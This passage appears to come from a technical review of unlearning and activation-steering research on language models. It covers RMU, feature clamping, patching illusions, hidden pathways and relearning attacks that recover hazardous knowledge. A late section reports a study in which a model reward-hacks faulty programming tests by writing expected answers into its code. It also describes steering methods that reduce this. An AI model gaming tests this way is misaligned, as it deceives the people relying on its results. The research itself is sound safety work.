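To test the forecasts, the researchers retrained some of the models on a subset of the forgotten authors and measured recovery on the others. They gave the retain-only model the same training to account for new learning. Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. J-Access correlated more weakly with how many answers came back, at 0.35 overall and 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting. It barely predicted which individual facts would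 return, with AUROC scores of 0.504 and 0.555 for two versions.

RMU's results depended heavily on how it was trained. Song and colleagues compared RMU models classed as deeply or shallowly unlearned by a separate test, which copies activations between runs. Retraining brought back none of the forgotten answers in the deep models, which had a J-Access of 0.05, and 69.5% in the shallow ones, which had a J-Access of 0.59. This is evidence that some RMU settings resist this kind of retraining. But the researchers list no general usefulness score for either group, so the deep models may have been too damaged to recover. The facts were also invented, and the models had learned them late.

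J-Access became unreliable when the researchers trained models to lower it, because the training made the names harder for the lens to detect. A stronger penalty reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to measure knowledge without looking for any particular answer. They take questions about a subject and replace the names with invented ones, such as "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter". They then subtract the model's activation on each altered question from its activation on the original. They expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and to scatter if it doesn't. They call this scatter "activation fragmentation".

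One version averages the differences within ten batches of questions, rescales each average to length 1, and takes the mean squared distance between them. In Llama 3 8B, the distance was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for TOFU's invented authors. It was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models tested, though in one model the two values were close, at 1.12 and 1.15.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the Harry Potter questions repeatedly involve the same few characters, while the TOFU questions come from a collection that covers 200 different authors. Replacing many unrelated names could produce scattered differences even in a model that knew every author. Teaching a model about the TOFU authors and measuring the scatter again would show whether it comes from the variety of names or from missing knowledge.

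Peleg and colleagues then compared fragmentation with recovery in 44 to 45 unlearned models. More fragmentation went with less recovery from examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but with more recovery from an optimised suffix (0.45) and from steering (0.48). Each correlation uses a different measure of fragmentation, and no measure was reliably related to recovery by more than one method. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that examples in the prompt work best when the knowledge lies along one coherent direction, while the other methods work better when there are several.

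Their experiments also provide little evidence about displaced activations, because RMU hardly changed two of the three models. For Harry Potter, scatter rose from 0.507 to 0.509 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.594 to 0.595 in Llama 3 8B. The overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones barely changed either.

### Which measures can handle a displaced activation?

The formulas show what would happen if an edit added the same large vector to every activation on forget-set text. The table covers only the layer where each method takes its reading, and its entries are deduced from the formulas, not from experiments.

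| Method | Effect of the added vector |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Can favour the same letter on every question |
| PIR | None, because it cancels between options |
| Trained decoder | Small, if the decoder learns to ignore it |
| J-Access | Can push the name out of the top ten tokens |
| Fragmentation | None if the reworded question gets the same push. Otherwise the differences line up and the model appears to know the subject |

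Song and colleagues recalculated the Jacobian lens after unlearning and got stable results. Recalculating helps if unlearning has changed how the model represents text in general. But they calculate J from ordinary text, where RMU tries to keep activations normal, so J may not describe how later layers respond to a displaced activation. A high J-Access in an RMU model is still good evidence that the name remains accessible, but a low J-Access is harder to interpret.

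PIR and the trained decoder handle a constant vector best, but neither can recover an answer that the model hasn't computed. If a push in the early layers prevents retrieval, the knowledge may still be intact despite a low reading from any of these methods. The evidence of removal would be much stronger if the reading stayed low after researchers undid the push and confirmed that the later layers were working normally again.

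## What can be concluded from an experiment that pushes activations off-distribution?

Researchers often change a feature, see the model's behaviour change, and conclude that the model uses that feature for that behaviour. This conclusion only follows if the model could have produced the changed activation itself. Otherwise, the experiment may only show how the model responds to a state it never enters on its own. For example, clamping a feature might stop a model from answering biology questions by reversing a signal the model relies on, or by starting a computation that no real text would start.

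An experiment that pushes activations off-distribution still shows that the edit is enough to change the behaviour, which may be all a safety method needs. But the experiment alone can't show how the unedited model works.

### Natural parts can make an unnatural whole

Patching replaces part of one text's activation with the same part of another's. Both parts come from real text, but the combination can still be unnatural, as Grant and colleagues prove with the disc example described earlier. If coordinates are measured from the disc's centre, patching the first coordinate of a source activation (u₁, u₂) into a target (v₁, v₂) gives (u₁, v₂), which is √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. For a disc of radius r, this distance is greatest when the source is (r, 0) and the target is (0, r), which puts the patched activation outside the disc, r√2 from the centre.

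The general proof builds up an activation one coordinate at a time. If patching never leaves a set of activations, then repeated patching can reach every combination of the values that each coordinate takes in the set, so the set must contain all of them. The only convex sets that do are the axis-aligned boxes mentioned earlier, so if the natural region has any other convex shape, some patches will leave it.

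Grant and colleagues measured how far activations in language models move from natural ones under three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a set of directions so that swapping an activation's components along them produces the answer expected for another input. The researchers used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into another set. For each method, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The researchers don't conclude that findings from these methods are wrong, because a divergence can be harmless.

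### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, changing a component from 5 to 2 has no effect if later layers depend only on its sign.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a network adds the outputs of three hidden units to get a score. It assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the intervention adds the difference between the class averages to each class B input.

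| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit moves both B inputs into class A, so it is a complete success if judged only by the resulting classifications. But for the first B input, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. When Grant and colleagues projected the edited activation back onto the natural A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the input was no longer classified as A.

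An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of this network has a third class, C. It classifies the first edited B input as A until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, then as C. Without the edit, no context value below 1 produces C. An experiment that used only context values of 0.75 or below would miss the switch to C.

Whether a divergence from normal activations matters depends on the claim being made. If an edit works through a hidden pathway, it can still control the output, but the pathway undermines the claim that the edit reveals how the network normally produces that output.

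To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended meaning. In a language model of about 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller.

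### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described a way patching can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the third carries the signal. They call the first coordinate disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

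Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that an input of 5 would give, but the third coordinate is still 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected coordinate and added half of it to the dormant one.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first inside the MLP block of layer 8 and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

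| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but replacing only its component along one direction did considerable harm. Most of that harm disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect, which suggests it was a real part of the model's computation.

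"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit to the weights. Such an edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway and change the fact that the model states, even if the edited layer doesn't store that fact. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third coordinate of the copying network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it loses 80% of its effect.

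That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but the patching formula gives no loss. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test after rescaling, because the network has only one output, so the matrix reads only one direction. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the matrix reads many directions, the test separated the two cases.

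Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The model's preference for the right name can fall by about half without changing its answer, for example when the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

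The disagreement is mostly about what a successful patch means. Wu and colleagues regard an unexpected pathway as a discovery about the network, while Makelov and colleagues ask whether the model uses it on real inputs. The sides have also worked together: Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) list Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, as a co-author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

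### A test with known answers

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions work by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen, in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king.

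Each configuration has 24 planted units. Each unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention can activate the unit by pushing u·x above b.

The experiment used four kinds of pathway. Some added new units that affect the output directly, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread the same drive over 64 neurons. The fourth kind spread it over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual. The researchers labeled each successful intervention by switching the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

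Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the later layers instead of the edited activation. For each neuron, it records the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with every later MLP neuron held within its range, and measures how much support the answer loses:

HPC = max(0, m − m′)/m₀

Here m is the chosen answer's lead over the alternative after the intervention, m′ is that lead when the neurons are held within their natural ranges, and m₀ is the typical lead on natural prompts. If m is 4, m′ is 1 and m₀ is 3, HPC is 1, because activity outside the natural ranges added 3 to the lead, as much as the typical lead on natural prompts. An edit that later layers ignore has an HPC of zero.

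The table shows how well each measure distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from other successes. Each range covers AUROC scores across models and tasks, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
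| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Many of the distance scores are below 0.5, which means interventions using a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change determine the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Keeping only the interventions with the smallest distances could therefore make the problem worse.

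HPC's high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because those pathways produce the kind of activity that HPC removes. The last column is a harder test. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in most cases, but no measure was reliably better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task.

Optimisation made it common for interventions to succeed through the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the easily visible pathways in place, those pathways supplied most of the support for the answer in 81% to 100% of successes. When they stopped DAS from using the main directions of natural variation, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

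In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers largely stopped unrestricted DAS from relying on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the main natural directions, nearly all its remaining successes still went through the planted pathways.

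### Do ordinary models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways. Among successful interventions using standard methods, including full patches, differences between averages, and DAS, at most 0.8% had an HPC above 1 in every model and task.

Restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B also gave reassuring results. When the researchers excluded only the largest direction of variation and the direction that DAS normally finds, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a real signal can extend beyond a few main directions.

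In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1, with the same exclusions. All of these came from interventions on the last token at layer 20, which drove normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate when HPC holds neurons in range, which could exaggerate the result. Full patches at the same token and layer produced no such cases.

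Liu and Chen tested this survey's sensitivity by applying the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models. It caught 80% to 94% of them when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual. The low rates in ordinary models therefore rule out heavy reliance on pathways that push single neurons out of range, at least in these tasks, but provide little evidence about pathways that depend on unusual combinations. HPC also examines only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss pathways through attention or other tokens.

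### What this means for clamping and RMU

Liu and Chen's interventions had to produce a particular answer, such as "she" instead of "he". Unlearning tests usually require only that the model stop giving the right answer, which is much easier to cause by accident. A large push can do this without any hidden pathway, by weakening the rest of the activation until no pathway works properly.

Clamping feature 9163 to −20 changed gemma-2b-it's answer to the question about antibiotic resistance, but setting the feature to zero did not. Zero is a more natural value, since the feature doesn't fire on most text, and the result of that edit is no evidence that the model needs the feature for this question. The model could still use it, because other features may carry the same information and make up for its loss. The clamp to −20 supports only therather narrow claim that a large push along this direction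 at these tokens can prevent the right answer.

The activations that RMU displaces are off-distribution for the original model but normal for the retrained model, which produces them whenever it reads hazardous text. They are therefore valid evidence of how the retrained model behaves, but not of how the original model represented biology, especially since RMU's target direction was random.

Deleting RMU's directions is also an intervention, so it might restore the answers through a hidden pathway that the original model didn't use. That would matter for a claim about how the original model retrieved the answers, but much less for the claim that the information is still in the weights, because even an unnatural pathway needs that information to produce the right answers.

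### Controls for a claim about mechanism

Each of these controls tests a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal norm, at the same tokens | Any push of this size would do the same | The chosen direction may just cause a breakdown at a lower strength |
| Graded doses, starting within the natural range | Only extreme strengths have an effect | A natural mechanism can have a threshold too |
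| Mean or resampled values in place of zero or a negative number | The unnatural value caused the effect | Natural values can form an unnatural combination |
| Downstream checks, such as HPC | Later neurons caused the effect by leaving their ranges | The pathway may be visible only in combinations |
| New examples and contexts | The edit works only on the examples used to find it | It may still fail in contexts nobody tried |

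A random push used as a control for a clamp should move the activation as far as the clamp does at each token. That distance is the feature's strength plus the size of the negative value it is clamped to. Farrell and colleagues tried random directions for their clamps and got different results in two models, so testing one model isn't enough. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions also barely overlaps with the directions in which natural activations vary. A stricter control would push along the difference between two unrelated natural activations, rescaled to the same length.

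Pushing activations along a direction by increasing amounts is most informative when the report marks where their natural range ends. If the effect grows steadily within that range, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction. If the effect appears only far outside the range, the result is ambiguous, because even a meaningful change can have little effect until it is large enough to leave a plateau, a region where the model's output barely changes.

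Researchers resample a feature by replacing its strength with one from another text. This tests whether the model needs the original value, while clamping the feature to a negative number tests what happens at a value the SAE's encoder never produces. A resampled value can still conflict with the rest of the activation, as the disc example shows.

Downstream checks need some adaptation for unlearning. Researchers could keep later neurons within the ranges they show on ordinary biology questions and see whether the right answer returns. If it does, unusually strong activity was probably blocking it. But a large push can also make signals too weak. If normalisation reduces a neuron's input from 3 to 0.3, the neuron may stay well within its usual range, so this check would miss the change. Comparing how much each neuron varies between questions would be more likely to detect it.

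Testing on new examples matters most when the direction was trained. In one of their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this may only show that training can make the model return a chosen answer.

Distance from natural activations is worth reporting, but Liu and Chen's results are evidence against using it to decide which experiments to trust. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The library flags a patch as pernicious when its Mahalanobis distance and its effect are both large. This rule could miss a hidden pathway triggered by a small change and flag a genuine mechanism that needs a large change.

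Measuring a component's contribution is not a substitute for intervening on it. In two reward models, Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so a large contribution did not predict a large effect.

### Steering along a curve

A more direct test of whether leaving the natural region matters compares two edits with the same start and end, only one of which stays inside that region. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop, and they fitted a smooth curve through it.

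To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two days' average activations. The curve forms a loop, and the straight line cuts across it. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be only about 0.22 from the centre, where no single day is much closer than the others.

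When steering followed the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, but when it followed the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, steering along the straight line also made unrelated words more likely than any of the expected answers. The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it, so a smaller distance means more natural outputs.

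| Task | Along the fitted curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the distance was 2.8 times smaller along the curve. The two paths have the same endpoints, so the difference must come from the points in between. This is good evidence that some odd behaviour under steering comes from the path rather than the concept.

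Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for days of the week, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. They searched only within 32 main directions of natural variation, so the result doesn't rule out other paths that produce natural outputs through unnatural activations.

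Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show how steering activations along a straight line could lead to a false conclusion. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same mean and spread. To move its predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, they added half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. The mean moved, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Steering along a fitted curve kept the spread closer to its original value. Someone who had tried only the straight line might have concluded that the model can't represent the mean and the spread separately.

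These experiments use concepts with a simple order, so researchers can fit a curve through natural examples. There is no similar sequence of natural activations from knowing virology to not knowing it. For unlearning, the nearest equivalent is to move activations towards those the model produces when it really doesn't know an answer. LUNAR is designed to do this, but it matches only the average of those activations.

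## What do these methods do to ordinary requests?

RMU and negative clamping barely affect most ordinary requests, but they can ruin the answer to a harmless question that touches on the forbidden subject. Both methods combine a detector with a disruption that must be strong enough to stop the model from answering a question about a dangerous virus. Neither is designed to weaken the disruption when the subject is only mentioned in passing, so a false alarm can do as much damage as a correct detection.

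For example, the RMU model in Łucki and colleagues' study was answering a harmless question about protecting oneself from bacteria when its reply decayed from sensible advice into fragments. If they are right about the feedback loop, one false alarm could spoil the rest of a reply.

A long reply also gives the detector many chances to fire by mistake. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, 18% of 200-token replies would cause at least one. With a 1% chance per token, 87% would.

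### One word in a harmless question

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage a single term can do in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with the name of a coronavirus, which is common in the WMDP forget set. In an anatomy question about a damaged facial nerve, the virus became one of the four effects to choose from. The new option is absurd, so it should make the questions slightly easier. It did for the original Zephyr, but every unlearned model did worse.

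They tested NPO and DPO with two retain losses each, and the table shows the version that degraded most. WMDP accuracy is the average for biology and cybersecurity. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | With virus name, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
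| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The NPO and DPO versions degraded more than the RMU version, even though neither method uses a target vector. So a model can become fragile without a large push towards a fixed vector. Any training that ties a bad output to the words of a subject might have this effect.

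Longer phrases from the forget set lowered the RMU model's accuracy more. It was 52.7% with two-word phrases and 41.8% with 16-word phrases. The phrases were especially close in meaning to the documents they came from.

### An accidental backdoor

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone mislabels part of the training data so that a chosen trigger later produces a chosen output. In RMU, the forget set acts as the mislabelled data, its words are the triggers, and the target vector c·u is the false label. The retain loss acts as a defence by penalising changes to the model's activations on other text. But the retain set is general Wikipedia text, which probably contains few of the trigger words, so training does little to stop those words from shifting the model's activations when they appear in an anatomy quiz.

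This account fits the earlier finding that a fragment of one word can switch on RMU's distortion. But the comparison is loose, because the trigger in an ordinary backdoor is usually unrelated to the task, whereas unlearning is supposed to make the model respond to these words in hazardous texts. The fault is that one word can trigger the distortion in any text.

### Does the small-noise theorem describe RMU?

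The researchers also give a theorem about how a trigger word affects the output. They assume that the word changes the activation z to z + ε, where ε is small random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η in every direction. The change in the output, Δ, then approximately follows

Δ ~ N(0, η JᵀJ)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In one dimension, if J is 3 and η is 0.04, the activation typically changes by 0.2 and the output by 0.6. A larger η makes the output more random. The team therefore expected a larger c in RMU to cause more damage, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as c rose.

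The assumption fits RMU poorly because the proof replaces the network with a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. The RMU target had length 6.5 in Zephyr and 20 in Llama 3 8B, and the Adaptive RMU target was three times as long as the original activation. With pushes this large, normalisation makes the effect level off instead of growing in proportion to the push.

The theorem also assumes noise with mean zero, which pushes equally often in opposite directions, whereas RMU trains the model to push along one fixed vector. The theorem therefore predicts scattered errors, while a push in a fixed direction could favour the same answer letter on every question. Counting which wrong letters the models choose would help to distinguish these explanations. The effect of c doesn't distinguish them, because a push in a fixed direction should also do more harm as it grows.

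Dang and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring how activations at layer 7 changed on the altered questions. Along the two main directions of variation, the changes looked roughly normally distributed and centred near zero. But Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the check covered only a small part of the space. The standard way of finding the main directions also subtracts the average change first, which would centre the result on zero even if every activation had moved the same way.

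### Training with random noise

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), is meant to make the unlearned model less sensitive to disturbances in ordinary text. It adds fresh random noise to the original model's activations on retain-set text and trains the unlearned model to match the result. For RMU, the retain-set target changes from M₀(t) to M₀(t) + δ, where δ is small noise with variance ν.

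On the altered questions, RNA closed 40% of the accuracy gap between RMU and the original Zephyr, and 81% of the gap between Adaptive RMU and the original. For the methods in the table, MMLU accuracy changed by at most half a point, while WMDP accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points. RNA also raised RMU's accuracy on the altered questions from 34.4% to 47.3% in Llama 3 8B, and from 27.2% to 42.2% in Mistral 7B.

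These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the best result from a range of noise levels. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, gave about half of RNA's gain for RMU in Zephyr. With phrases of 2 to 16 words, RNA didn't help RMU, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Models trained with RNA also tended to relearn the hazardous knowledge from fewer examples.

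A second theorem estimates the probability that RNA cancels or reverses the increase in loss caused by a trigger word:

P ≈ ½ − (1/π) arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + r))

Here r compares how sensitive the loss is to the activation with and without the trigger. If η equals ν and r is 1, P is about 35%. The derivation contains a slip, because the variances it uses give √(1 + r²) instead of 1 + r. Correcting this lowers P to about 30%. In either version P never exceeds one half, which is a weak guarantee because very strong noise would make the loss as likely to fall as to rise.

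The theorem also assumes that the noise is present when the model answers, but RNA adds noise only during training. RMU's retain loss is a squared distance, so the output that minimizes it is the average of the noisy target. That average is M₀(t), the same target as without RNA. Any gain for RMU must therefore come from the randomness of the training steps, which may be why the gains were so uneven.

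### Why MMLU can miss the damage

Overall MMLU accuracy can hide serious problems in individual subjects. After RMU, Mistral 7B scored 58.2% on MMLU overall, but 25.0% on college biology, which is exactly chance, and 33.0% on computer security. In Llama 3 8B, adding RNA raised the college biology score from 34.7% to 60.4%, while the overall MMLU score barely changed, from 60.3% to 60.2%.

The overall score hides such changes partly because MMLU has 57 subjects, so a 45-point fall in accuracy in one subject would lower the average over subjects by only 0.8 points. Most questions in the other subjects contain no trigger words, so they don't test what happens when the detector fires by mistake. MMLU answers are also single letters, so the score can't show whether a longer reply would start well and break down after fifty words.

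Better tests would report results separately for the subjects closest to the forget set, insert forget-set words into unrelated questions, and have the model write long answers.

### Steering within a budget

Developers can limit disruption by triggering the push less often or making it smaller. The guardrails of Muhamed and colleagues trigger it less often but leave it just as large. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead looks for the strongest useful push that keeps the loss of general ability within a fixed limit.

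The study uses contrastive activation addition, which adds a multiple of the difference between average activations on opposite answers to the model's activations. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, for 56 combinations.

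For each one, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength with the largest effect, provided that the loss of accuracy on MMLU and two other tests stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to meet the budget, not just the measured change. Raj then tested these fixed settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and still met the budget.

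| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

When the test score could drop by at most 1 point, the best choice was usually not to steer at all. Settings failed much more often because the model lost ability than because steering lost its intended effect, which 23 of the 24 settings kept. Some of these failures may reflect measurement uncertainty, since 1 point is only 15 questions in a test of 1,500.

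Across all selected settings, steering with the learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Settings that passed the budget still harmed abilities it didn't cover. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on a school mathematics test fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and this loss tended to be larger when the push was longer relative to a typical activation (rank correlation 0.82).

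Steering affected written answers less predictably than multiple-choice ones. Steering sycophancy up or down moved it in the intended direction, but steering hallucination either way raised it by about the same amount. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply was unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1 8B when it was steered for refusal or hallucination. Raj had selected these settings with multiple-choice tests, which can't detect such failures.

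### Capping an activation instead of shifting it

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests a push that adjusts to each token. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating, such as by writing the expected answers into its code.

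They calculated a direction v from the difference between reasoning that commits to a hack and reasoning that declines one. Activation capping then limits the component along v to a threshold τ:

h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ)v

If τ is −8, a token with a component of −3 moves by 5, and one with a component of −10 doesn't move. Activation addition with a strength of −8 would move both by 8. The table shows the results of 60 attempts at the faulty problems and 60 at the original versions.

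| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Meek and colleagues measured the size of each push by its Mahalanobis length, averaged over all reasoning tokens, with untouched tokens counted as zero. For a fixed direction, this measure is proportional to the distance moved, so adding −2 is a quarter as large a push as adding −8. The smaller push still cut hacking from 27% to 3%, which is most of the benefit.

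Capping can change activations more than addition does. With a cap at −16, a token with a component of −3 moves by 13, while adding −2 moves it by only 2. The weakest cap left more hacking than the weakest addition. The differences in problems solved are too small to rank the methods, since the 90% interval for the unedited model runs from 65% to 83%. A prompt with rules against hacking also reduced hacking to 2%, but one contrary sentence from the user undid most of the improvement.

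On a different set of non-programming tasks, smaller pushes kept less of the benefit. The unedited model hacked 42% of these tasks and gave broken replies to 4%. Adding an optimised vector at strength 24 reduced hacking to 12%, with 6% broken replies. At strength 28, hacking fell to 6%, but broken replies rose to 11%. Capping showed the same trade-off, with 23% hacking and 3% broken replies at one threshold, and 18% hacking and 8% broken replies at a stricter one.

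A small change to the activations may be enough to counter reward hacking, because the model can already decline to hack and the edit only has to make that more likely. Making a model unable to answer questions it could answer before may take a larger change, since weak clamps of feature 9163 and RMU target vectors with small norms had little effect.

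## Can knowledge be removed instead of disabled, and when is disabling enough?

Whether disabling is enough depends on what people can do to the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers and users can only send it text, disabling only has to withstand prompts, because users can't delete directions from the model's activations or retrain its weights. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can do both, and the company can't take the copies back.

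### Who can change the model?

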